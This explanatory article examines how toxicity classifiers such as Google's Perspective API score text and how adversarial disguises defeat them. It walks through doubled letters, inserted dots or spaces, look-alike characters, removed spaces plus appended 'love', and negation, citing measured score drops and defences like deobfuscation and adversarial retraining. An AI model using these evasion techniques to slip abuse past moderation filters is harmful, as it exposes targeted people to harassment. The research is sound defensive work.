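# How toxicity classifiers miss disguised and implicit hate, and what that means for using their scores as a measure of harm

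## What a toxicity score is and how it is produced

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model trained on human ratings to give text a toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. News sites sort comments by these scores so moderators can find the worst ones quickly. Social scientists use the scores to count online abuse, and developers of language models use them to filter training text and grade what the finished models write. The best-known classifier is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

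Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI team and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017. Roberts (2017), in *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*, reported that The New York Times and Wikipedia had by then worked with it for months. The Economist and The Guardian had just signed on. The Times had reason to take part, since its moderators reviewed about 11,000 comments a day before publication and, according to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, it had comments on only about a tenth of its articles.

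By February 2021, the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). It ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement.

### Toxicity, hate speech and harm

At launch, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make the reader leave the discussion, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). The definition combines a property of the text, rudeness, with a likely effect on the reader.

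Hate speech differs from toxicity because it targets people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity, and it need not be rude. Harm differs from both because it is an effect on a person, such as fear, silence or sometimes violence. Swearwords about a referee are toxic but are not hate speech. A polite argument that members of one religion should lose the vote is hate speech, though a reader who judges by tone will find nothing toxic in it. Posting a writer's home address without comment under their article can do more harm than either. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that some asked about hate speech or political incivility but measured toxicity, without mentioning the difference.

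Even the link the definition asserts between rude text and readers leaving holds only some of the time. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) cites a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment on a project said they took part less afterwards. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who removed toxic content from social media feeds and found that users then spent less time there.

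### From comments to labels

Producing a toxicity score starts with choosing which comments people will rate. Wulczyn and colleagues described how they made this choice in the collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation that led to Perspective. They asked raters whether comments on Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack, which is a narrower category than toxicity, but the procedure is much the same. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of the added comments, 16.9% were attacks.

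This works out to about 13,200 of the 13,500 attacks in the combined set coming from the blocked users. The classifier therefore learned to recognise attacks almost entirely from comments by people whose abuse an administrator had already recognised. Abuse too polite or cryptic to get its author blocked was unlikely to be in the set.

At least ten crowd workers then judged each comment. Each worker had to pass a test first, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. Agreement between workers was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is ordinary for the subject. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

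According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Perspective's own raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Their instructions, as Rieder and Skop quote them, counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires both rudeness and likely departure, but the "or" let raters mark a comment for either one alone. A grumpy remark that would drive nobody away could earn the label, and in principle a courteous insult to a whole people could too, since it may well make its targets leave. Nobody outside Jigsaw can check whether raters used the "or" that way, because Jigsaw did not document who they were or how they worked.

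It matters who the raters were. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey study, links people's ratings to their own experience of harassment, whether they belong to a group that harassers often target, and their attitudes towards filtering. Even experienced raters can disagree widely. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five experienced raters the same 1,000 tweets and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the number of tweets each rater called toxic ranged from 12 to 103.

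The crowd workers also saw each comment without the conversation around it, and the finished classifier scores text the same way, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what was said before. "I know where you live" gets the same score whether it comes from an old friend or a stalker. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* reports that people judge a higher share of comments toxic when they can see the context, which suggests that labels made without it undercount abuse. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, a limit missing from its documentation.

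### From labels to a number

Ten raters' judgements of a comment have to be combined into one label before a model can learn from them. Developers treat this label, called the ground truth, as the correct answer when they train or test a system. Wulczyn and colleagues tried two ways of making it. Majority voting gives the same label to a comment that six of ten raters call an attack and a comment that all ten do. The other method uses the fraction of raters who call the comment an attack, so seven out of ten becomes 0.7. Training on fractions worked better, even for predicting what the majority would say.

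The choice of training label also determines what the score means. A model trained on the fraction of raters who objected to a comment predicts that fraction, while a model trained on the majority vote predicts the chance that most raters would object. Neither score measures how harmful a comment is, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled death threat that half the readers miss.

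Jigsaw has described Perspective's score in more than one way. In the launch announcement, the score measured how similar a comment was to comments that people had called toxic. In later documentation, quoted by Rieder and Skop, it was the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. The strongest interpretation appears in a copy of the documentation on Modsys's site, where a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Some simple arithmetic shows why this last interpretation is hard to defend.

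Jigsaw normalised the scores, Hartmann and colleagues report, against an artificial sample in which half the texts were toxic. Real comment streams usually contain far fewer. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), a scale that stretches out the regions near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 are both nine points, but the first adds 0.36 in log-odds and the second adds 2.40, because the odds have gone from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1. Now suppose a score s is exactly right on a half-toxic sample. In a stream where a share π of the texts is toxic, the corrected probability p satisfies

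ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(s/(1−s)) + ln(π/(1−π)),

provided that toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same in both places. A score of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85. If one text in ten is toxic, the correction is −2.20, the sum is −1.35, and p comes out at about 0.21. If toxic comments are as rare as personal attacks were in Wikipedia's random sample, p drops to about 0.02.

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap on 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK general election, sampled evenly from across the range of Perspective's scores. For a tweet that scored about 0.7, the probability that most raters would call it toxic was only 0.2. This is close to the one-in-ten figure above, but the similarity is only suggestive, because they did not test for the cause and strict raters would produce a similar gap. Whatever the cause, anyone who read those scores as probabilities would have greatly overestimated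 the abuse.

### Thresholds and errors

Many users only check whether a score is above a threshold they have picked, and count the text as toxic if it is. Perspective let publishers, or even readers, choose that threshold.

Suppose people judge comments A and B toxic and comments C and D harmless, and a classifier scores the four at 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses B, one of the two toxic comments. Its miss rate, the share of texts people judge toxic that it calls non-toxic, is therefore 50%. Papers about attacks on classifiers sometimes call this the attack success rate. C is a false positive, a harmless text that the classifier calls toxic. No threshold classifies all four comments correctly, because C scores higher than B. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches B but still flags C, and raising it to 0.7 clears C but still misses B.

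AUC measures how well a classifier ranks texts, apart from any threshold. It is the chance that a random toxic text scores above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The four comments make four such pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Perspective reached 0.899 on the election tweets even though its scores badly overstated toxicity, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged. A good AUC therefore doesn't show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the text is toxic, or where to put the threshold. Vidgen and colleagues counted two toxic tweets to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7, and the two thresholds gave different pictures of when the abuse arrived.

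Both kinds of error appeared on the first day. Roberts typed in a sarcastic compliment that ended in a fairly new political insult, and Perspective scored it at 4%. A resigned saying about life that contains a swearword scored very high. In slides on Data Council's site, Jigsaw gives a subtler example of a false positive, in which a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. Jigsaw attributes this to the training data, in which groups that people often attack appear too often in toxic comments, so the names of those groups become evidence of toxicity.

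### How a classifier reads text

Before a model can process a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. "Unkindness" could be one token, three ("un", "kind", "ness") or ten (one for each letter).

A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary. According to Rieder and Skop, an earlier production version of Perspective was a model of this kind, which replaced each word with an embedding (a long list of numbers that places words of similar meaning near one another) and passed the sequence to a neural network. The vocabulary of such a model includes "idiot" but probably not "idiiot", in which case the network receives a blank in place of the insult.

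Subword models, such as Google's BERT, keep a list of common word fragments and build rare words from them, so they can process any word. But changing one letter can split a familiar word into fragments that never appeared in an insult in the training data.

The simplest character-based models count short sequences of letters. For example, "idiot" contains "idi", "dio" and "iot", and the misspelling "idiiot" still contains two of the three. Wulczyn and colleagues found that models using character sequences outperformed those using words in every comparison they made. With their simplest model and majority labels, switching from words to character sequences raised the AUC from 0.946 to 0.962. They suspected that this was because swearwords are spelled in varied ways.

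Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) brought this approach to Perspective in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. Their model takes bytes as input, the numbers in which a computer stores characters. At each position it weights and combines blocks of one to four bytes, so it learns its own fragments and needs no fixed vocabulary. It was trained on 38 million rated records, skewed heavily towards English. The new model did slightly worse on English than a subword model that Jigsaw had tailored to online comments, but better in many of the other languages. Experiments on Perspective from 2017 and 2023 may therefore have tested quite different models.

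### Where the failures come from

Disguised spelling changes the tokens of an offensive word so that the classifier no longer recognises it but people still do. A text changed in this way is called an adversarial example. The day after Google's Perspective API launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues used such texts to lower its toxicity scores, as they report in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017).

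A classifier can misread even correctly spelled text when the meaning depends on how words combine. If certain words raise the score, "idiot" raises it even in "not an idiot", and a run of friendly words can weaken the effect of a hostile one.

Classifiers have the most trouble with toxic meaning that the writer never states. Explicit toxicity uses swearwords, slurs or open insults, which classifiers learn most readily. Implicit toxicity conveys abuse through inference, stereotype, irony or euphemism, without an offensive word. Coded language, also known as dog whistles, uses words that look harmless to outsiders but carry a hateful meaning for insiders. Examining spelling more closely does not help a classifier detect implicit or coded toxicity. If the raters were outsiders too, they will have missed the hateful meaning, and the classifier learns their mistaken labels as ground truth.

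## Misspellings, inserted punctuation and substituted characters

On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took nine phrases that Jigsaw had put on the demonstration website and tried to disguise the insults in them. The phrases were samples of how people argue about climate change, Brexit and the US election. The researchers had no access to the model or its training data, but they could type in a phrase and read the score, like any visitor to the site.

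The nine phrases scored between 79% and 91% originally and between 2% and 20% after the changes. A sentence about climate change that ended "you're an idiot" fell from 84% to 20% when "idiot" became "idiiot". In other phrases, the researchers swapped two letters, put a dot inside a word or put spaces between its letters. They chose the errors for variety and didn't search for the most damaging one, so a determined attacker could have lowered the scores further. But nine successes can't show how often such changes fail, and the researchers noted that Perspective did somewhat better when they altered toxic words at random.

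In the same study, most misspelled or random words got the same toxicity score, 34%. A change that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of disguised words and reuse it.

### How an extra letter removes the evidence

Both observations make sense if Perspective was then a word-based classifier, which replaces every string outside its vocabulary, such as "idiiot", with the same placeholder. In training, "idiot" appeared mostly in comments that raters called toxic, while the placeholder stood for surnames, typing errors and other rare strings, so it is weak evidence either way. The score then depends on the rest of the sentence, which is a mostly inoffensive remark about the climate.

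If the model turns all unknown words into the same blank, they all get the same score, which would explain the 34%. It would also explain why the same changes worked in other phrases, since the disguise affects the word itself and the surrounding phrase matters less. Hosseini and colleagues couldn't look inside the model to check this.

Other changes and other models produce similar results. If the software treats a dot as a boundary, "st.upid" becomes "st" and "upid", neither of which is normally used as an insult. A subword model might split "idiiot" into "id", "ii" and "ot", which also occur in many harmless words.

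Log-odds show how much evidence a change removes. In the simplest kind of classifier, every token has a weight, and the score p satisfies

ln(p/(1−p)) = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where b is a constant and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n tokens. Changing one word changes one term, so the difference between the two log-odds is the weight that the disguise removed. For the climate sentence, 84% is 1.66 and 20% is −1.39. The extra letter therefore removed about 3.04, which means that it divided the odds by 21. Here is the same calculation for one example of each kind of change that Hosseini and colleagues tried:

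| Change | Score before | Score after | Log-odds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled letter ("idiiot") | 84% | 20% | 3.04 |
| Swapped letters ("stuipd") | 89% | 17% | 3.68 |
| Dot inside the word ("st.upid") | 86% | 2% | 5.71 |
| Spaces between letters ("S c r e w") | 79% | 17% | 2.91 |

In percentage points, the dot did about a third more damage than the doubled letter. In log-odds it did nearly twice as much.

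The real model was more complicated than a sum of weights. Putting dots in both "idiots" and "uneducated" removed 3.93 from one phrase, but a dot in "idiots" alone removed 4.19 from another. If every insult had a fixed positive weight and all unknown strings counted alike, disguising two insults could not remove less than disguising one of them.

### Disguises made by machines and by people

Hosseini and colleagues made their changes by hand. Two years later, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) automated the process in *White-to-Black*. They trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used their access to its internal workings to calculate which single-character substitutions would distort its scores most. They then trained a second neural network to imitate those choices, and it was 19 to 39 times faster than the calculation.

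They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored each one below 0.5, and only then sent them to Google's Perspective. The average Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, after about five substitutions per comment. Changes designed to fool one classifier therefore also worked, though less well, against another. This weakens one of the defences Hosseini and colleagues proposed, which was to block users for a while after several failed attempts. Someone who practises on a different classifier, or borrows spellings that already work, makes few failed attempts for the service to detect.

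Gil and colleagues report that Perspective misclassified 42% of the altered comments, but that figure includes comments whose scores only dropped to uncertain. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and everything between as uncertain, so a moderator using a threshold of 0.5 may well have caught many of the uncertain comments.

The researchers also checked that people could still recognize the abuse. Five annotators judged 150 sentences, and no annotator saw both versions of the same sentence. They labeled 89.8% of the original toxic sentences as toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. The version of the attack used to alter these sentences was different from the one used on Perspective. In tests on the researchers' own classifier, the version shown to annotators needed more substitutions per sentence, so using it probably made the check harder to pass.

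People who want to get past a filter don't usually calculate which letters to substitute. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 spellings that people had used, from more than 18 million sentences. They grouped words that sound alike, treating look-alike characters as the letters they imitate, so "mor0ns" is grouped with "morons" and "dirrrty" with "dirty". People also hyphenate words and capitalize letters to highlight a word inside another, as in "democRATs".

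TextBugger, an earlier attack program, had a reputation for realistic typing errors. But when Le and colleagues used it to disguise a list of offensive words, only 7.1% of its spellings appeared in 34 million comments on news sites, compared with 55.7% of the spellings in their own collection. A test built from invented misspellings can therefore measure how well a classifier handles text that few people write.

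Le and colleagues tested the real spellings on Perspective with 200 toxic comments. They call their measure precision, but the sample had no harmless comments, so it can only be the share of toxic comments that Perspective caught. Perspective caught 95% of the original comments, 90% when a quarter of each sentence was randomly altered, and 82% when half was. When their program instead chose the most influential words and the most damaging spellings, drawing on both its own collection of spellings and TextBugger's, Perspective caught 12%.

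Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, altered one important word per sentence, using a spelling from the same kind of collection, and had crowd workers reject any result that didn't look like something a person would write. This left 1,339 of 2,120 sentences. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed 18.6% of the original sentences and 32.8% of the altered ones. The next best classifier missed 44.3% of the altered ones.

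Workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences in which a word had letters removed or replaced with symbols, but only about 11% of those that used capitals to form a second word, as in "repubLIEcans". Writers need readers to recognise the insult, which limits how heavily they can disguise it.

### Correcting the text before scoring it

The most obvious defense is to undo the disguise before scoring the comment. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018) run a deobfuscation filter before Perspective. The filter searches a comment for anything resembling an entry in a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike characters, breaks within words and repeated letters, and replaces each match with the normal spelling.

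They tested the filter on 24 comments from the demonstration site, with 1,000 random disguises of each at two strengths. Without the filter, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 comments at the milder strength and 22 at the heavier one. With the filter, the average returned to within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the milder strength and 20 at the heavier one, and the largest remaining shortfall was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long with the filter.

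These results overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because the researchers made its word list by scoring every word in the same 24 comments. The list therefore already contained the insults the filter had to find. In real use, someone has to keep the list up to date. The researchers also didn't test harmless text with odd spelling, so the experiment doesn't measure the filter's false-positive rate. A filter that treats "5" as "s" and ignores gaps could find an insult in a part number or across two adjacent harmless words.

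In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues suggested using a general spell-checker, which needs no list of insults, but warned that it might increase false alarms. Ye and colleagues tested four correctors on disguised words written by people. Google's search suggestions did best overall, restoring 75.5% of the words, but they restored only 32.2% of those with substituted symbols, while a simple program called pyspellchecker restored 80.9% of those. Repeated letters, which people can add without limit, were hard for all four, and success rates ranged from 29% to 70%.

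Ye and colleagues suspect that pyspellchecker did well because it always returns its best guess, while the other tools leave a word unchanged when their confidence is low. Always guessing would cause mistakes on ordinary comments, which are full of names and slang that no dictionary contains. For example, TextBugger disguises "dumb" as "dub", and a corrector that reverses this would also change "dub" to "dumb" in comments about dub music. All the sentences in *NoisyHate* were toxic, so these mistakes couldn't show up. Correction can also remove part of an insult. Changing "democRATs" back to "democrats" removes the comparison to rats.

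Le and colleagues found that correction works much better against disguised spellings generated by programs than against those people actually use. One program that swapped letters for accented versions fooled RoBERTa, a widely used language model that they had trained to detect abuse, almost every time. Stripping the accents first cut its success rate to between 5% and 17%. Attacks using human spellings still succeeded in 74% of cases even with three layers of correction combined, averaged over two models and three datasets.

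### Training on altered text and reading characters

Another defence is to leave the text unchanged and train the classifier on disguised words. Hosseini and colleagues thought this might help but doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. Le and colleagues tried it with BERT. They added one altered version of each original text to the training data, using spellings from a separate collection of news comments. Before this training, their attack got 71% to 82% of the toxic texts past the model, depending on the dataset. Afterwards, it got 30% to 41% past.

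The benefit shrank when the attack could also use TextBugger's misspellings. It then succeeded in 72% of cases on one dataset and 67% on another, compared with 82% and 88% without the extra training. Le and colleagues trained a third model on the sounds of words instead of their letters. The human spellings fooled it in 2% to 15% of cases, since most of them preserve the sound. But with TextBugger's misspellings added, the attack succeeded in 86% and 92% of cases on the same two datasets, slightly more often than against ordinary BERT. Each model had learned to handle the kind of disguise its developers had in mind, which is one reason other researchers have repeatedly had people attack a model and then retrained it.

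Perspective's byte-based model has no fixed vocabulary, so misspelled words can't fall outside it. Lees and colleagues tested it on English news comments in which they replaced letters with look-alikes or sometimes deleted vowels. They raised the chance of altering each letter from 0 to 50% in ten-point steps. On unaltered comments, the model ranked toxic above harmless text about as well as the older Perspective model and two subword models. It did better than those three at every level of disguise, but all four got worse as the disguise increased.

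After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the byte-based model's AUC returned to 0.860, its level on clean text. A subword model given the same training reached 0.845, about two points below its own result on clean text. So byte-based models gain more from training on altered text, but they still need that training.

This test provides more evidence about false positives than the others because it included harmless comments altered in the same way. A model that simply treated strange spelling as a sign of abuse would have raised the scores of toxic and harmless comments alike, and its AUC would not have recovered. The test still gives no false-positive rate at any particular threshold, and the researchers warn that their random substitutions don't represent what real attackers write.

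English-language users didn't get the new model at first. Jigsaw launched it on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective had not supported before, and planned to move the existing languages to it later.

### How things stand in 2025 and 2026

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report that Perspective "now" gives high scores to the altered phrases from 2017. They posted the paper in May 2025 but almost certainly ran their tests in spring 2019. One entry in their reference list has an access date of 1 May 2019, they cite nothing later than that year, and their only human check was the opinion of their classmates at a final project presentation.

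Perspective did get better at scoring disguised insults, but unevenly. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found that its scores for the original insults rose between February and September 2017. When Ye and colleagues entered some of the published disguises in 2022, the sentence with "idiiot" scored 0.88, up from 0.20, and the one with "mo.ron" scored 0.86, up from 0.13. But a sentence that Gil and colleagues had brought down to 0.07 by changing one letter of "bullshit" had risen only to 0.55.

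None of these researchers could say what Jigsaw had changed. The byte-based model probably doesn't explain the English scores, given how Jigsaw launched it. Training on newer comments, possibly including the published examples, is a more plausible explanation. If so, high scores on famous examples show that the model has learned those spellings, but are only weak evidence that it will recognize new ones.

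Kahu and Ahuja's own experiment supports this reading, since they found new weaknesses at a time when the old examples had stopped working. They altered 20,705 tweets from a collection of hate speech and counted how many left the toxic category, which they defined as scores above 0.66:

| Class of change | Left the toxic category | Including tweets that got no score |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 31.2% | 31.2% |
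| Invisible characters | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Altered word boundaries | 78.5–79.8% | 78.5–83.4% |
| Most effective combination | 79.8% | 86.8% |

As in *White-to-Black*, some of these tweets only moved to an uncertain middle category. Swapping letters lowered the average score by 18 points, and altering word boundaries lowered it by 40 to 47 points. The last column matters because Perspective sometimes returned no score, only a message that it needed more training data for the language. If the publisher's system posts unscored comments automatically, the disguise works as well as if the score had been low.

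These measurements are of a 2019 system, so the 86.8% can't be taken as Perspective's miss rate in 2025. In 2022, Ye and colleagues collected the most recent Perspective scores in any of these studies. They found that one human-written misspelling per sentence got about a third of toxic sentences past Perspective.

Newer studies mostly examine other classifiers and other languages. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish safety classifier that labels text in five categories, including hate and crime. They disguised 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's yes-or-no labels changed. An average of 8.7% changed, which fell to 3.0% when they added a step that restores normal spelling. This step completely undid look-alike letters, but it only reduced the changed labels from 12.4% to 7.8% for a heavy combination of disguises.

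Górski and colleagues had already used look-alike letters, digits for letters and missing Polish accents in training, and these disguises changed 5.5%, 7.1% and 2.6% of the labels. Repeated letters and inserted spaces, which weren't in the training data, changed 14.6% and 10.0%. The five disguises aren't equally severe, so training may not explain the whole difference, but Le and colleagues found the same pattern. Górski and colleagues point out that their defence reverses changes they had made themselves, so the test is partly circular. Since the prompts were harmful, the test also doesn't measure false positives.

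The ranking is similar in Korean. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on disguised text still made errors on 27% of texts whose changed spelling kept the pronunciation, 29% of those with look-alike characters or letters from another script, 35% of those with altered spacing and syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emojis.

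Developers still use the 2018 remedy. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for finding toxicity in game chat, converts digits and symbols into the letters they resemble before it scores a message. For example, it changes "1" to "i" and "5" to "s", so a harmless "15" becomes "is". *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests language models that work as moderators on Chinese writing in which characters have been taken apart or replaced with look-alikes from other scripts, presented both as text and as images.

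*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines communities around otome games (romantic story games) and finds some form of disguise in nearly 40% of the toxic passages sampled from the Chinese network Weibo. The disguised posts received an average of 26.76 comments, against 8.37 for openly toxic ones, though this doesn't show that the disguise attracted the comments. Words that sound or look like the offensive one made up only 5.03% of the toxic passages, and emojis another 1.79%, while community slang and memes accounted for 26.49%. A spelling corrector can do little about slang and memes, because the words are already spelled as their writers intended.

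## Negation and added harmless words

Negation can cause errors even when every word is spelled correctly. The simplest kind of classifier adds a fixed weight to the log-odds for each word, so "not" has the same weight in every sentence. That weight would have to be strongly negative to cancel "idiot" in "you're not an idiot", but positive in "you're not fit to live here", which is harmless without "not". Since "not" appears in all kinds of comments, training will tend to leave its weight near zero.

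A classifier that counts word pairs, or a neural network that processes words in order, can in principle learn that "not" changes the meaning of what follows, but it needs examples. People online presumably call each other idiots far more often than they deny that someone is one, so "idiot" is nearly always a sign of abuse in the training data.

### Negated insults

On the day they misspelled the nine demonstration phrases, Hosseini and colleagues also negated them:

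| Phrase after negation | Score before | Score after | Log-odds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… you're not an idiot" | 84% | 73% | 0.66 |
| "They're not stupid, it's getting warmer …" | 86% | 74% | 0.77 |
| "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" | 90% | 83% | 0.61 |
| "not idiots. not backward thinking people …" | 80% | 74% | 0.34 |
| "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 84% | 0.66 |
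| "It's not stupid and wrong" | 89% | 83% | 0.51 |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" | 90% | 81% | 0.75 |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" | 80% | 65% | 0.77 |
| "Will not screw you trump supporters" | 79% | 68% | 0.57 |

All nine still scored at least 65%. Bringing the first sentence from 84% down to 50% would require its log-odds to fall by 1.66, but adding "not" lowered them by only 0.66. Doubling a letter in "idiot" had lowered them by 3.04, so a typing error had more than four times the effect of a word that reverses the meaning. In the fourth phrase, the researchers inserted "not" four times and deleted it once, and the score hardly changed.

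Errors on negated comments are false positives, whereas disguised spelling causes misses. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano call negation a "polarity attack", but someone who wants to post abuse gains nothing from negating it. The errors hurt people whose comments are held back when they write in someone's defence.

Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano negated 24 demonstration comments and found that the scores tended to fall between February and September 2017 but stayed above 50%. To correct this, they deleted negated insults before scoring. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%, and the text left after deletion, "If they voted for Hilary they are", scored 25%. Ending the sentence with "clever" instead gave 24%. Deletion brought most of the 24 comments below 50%, but this filter, like their spelling filter, relies on a list compiled from the same comments and would not change "nobody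 here thinks you're an idiot".

### Harmless words that outweigh hateful ones

If a classifier adds up evidence from each word, a writer can also lower the score by adding harmless words. Suppose a comment scores 0.84 and each added friendly word lowers the log-odds of toxicity by 0.1. Seventeen such words bring the score just below 0.5, even though the insult is still there.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested this on seven hate speech classifiers that they rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two used character sequences and were trained on Wikipedia comments collected by Wulczyn and colleagues. The other five used words and were trained on three collections of tweets. The largest collection had 24,783 tweets, labelled hateful, merely offensive or neither. The second had 15,809, which the researchers divided into racist or sexist tweets and ordinary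 ones. The smallest had 2,435, and its hateful tweets were aimed at refugees and Muslims.

The classifiers made many mistakes even on unaltered text. Gröndahl and colleagues measured them by F1, which combines the share of hateful texts a classifier catches with the share of its hate labels that are correct, and where 1 is perfect. The six classifiers, out of seven, that sorted text into two classes scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on text from the collection they were trained on, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on the other collections. The researchers also tested five classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and four of them labeled most of the tweets hateful. The fifth got 89% right, but only because its small vocabulary lacked more than 40% of the words in an average tweet, and it treated unknown words as a sign of harmlessness.

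A single word could also change Perspective's score greatly. Inserting a swearword into "You are great" raised the sentence's toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82, an increase of 4.99 in log-odds.

The researchers then altered the hateful test texts in six ways. They swapped two letters inside words, replaced letters with digits, split words with a space, removed all the spaces, or appended 10 to 50 harmless words. The harmless words came either from a list of common English words or from the non-hateful part of the training data. To see whether training on altered text would help, they doubled each training set with altered copies. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 for hateful text in each group of classifiers:

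| Change | Character-based | After retraining | Word-based | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.43–0.76 | – |
| Swapped letters | 0.55–0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Words split | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.38–0.75 |
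| Non-hateful words added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.67 | 0.01–0.50 | 0.27–0.74 |

Character-based classifiers withstood most changes to spelling and spacing better than word-based ones. Removing the spaces broke every word-based classifier because it turns each comment into a single unknown word, and retraining couldn't help because that word is different for every comment. But adding harmless words damaged the character-based classifiers more than any other change. Retraining on hateful texts padded with harmless words recovered much of the loss, because the classifiers learned to give the padding less weight.

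The padding barely affected one word-based classifier, whose F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.48 or 0.45. It was the only classifier with a separate class for offensive tweets, and most of its non-hateful training tweets were in that class. Everyday words are not evidence that a tweet is offensive, so adding them to hateful tweets didn't cause the classifier to label those tweets as merely offensive. Retraining this classifier on non-hateful padding lowered its F1 to 0.30.

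Gröndahl and colleagues also combined two of the changes, removing the spaces and appending the word "love". This reduced the word-based classifiers to 0.00–0.01 and the character-based ones to 0.52 and 0.55. Removing the spaces alone had reduced the character-based ones to 0.54 and 0.56, so adding "love" made little further difference to them. On Perspective, the combination lowered the scores of the nine 2017 phrases from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. TNW's *Google's AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with 'love'* (2018) attributed the fall to the added word, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the missing spaces.

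A later bachelor's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (Wunderlin, 2022), did separate them, in German. It used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is separate from the toxicity score and covers hostility towards people because of their identity. With the spaces removed, over 1,500 of the 2,550 texts got exactly the same score, about 0.70. Appending "Liebe", the German for love, lowered these texts' score to about 0.07. That fits a system that treats the run-together text as one unknown word and recognises only "Liebe". However, many texts without "Liebe" also scored 0.07, so it may be a default value.

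Wunderlin also repeated the English test. Altering the nine phrases lowered their toxicity scores by 0.28 on average, and only one fell below 0.4, so she concluded that Perspective had become much more robust. That conclusion depends on the threshold. Eight of the nine original phrases scored above 0.7, the threshold in Perspective's own demonstration, and none of the altered versions did.

Gröndahl and colleagues argue that padding exposes a basic fault in treating hate speech detection as a classification problem. They say classifiers label a text by which kind of evidence dominates it, when they should label it by whether it contains any hate at all. A comment that contains hate is hateful no matter how many ordinary words surround it. The researchers suggest going back to methods that look only for hateful keywords.

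A keyword method would still flag an insult padded with harmless words, but it would also flag every "not an idiot". Added words do sometimes make a hateful sentence harmless, for example when someone quotes it and adds that it is deeply hurtful.

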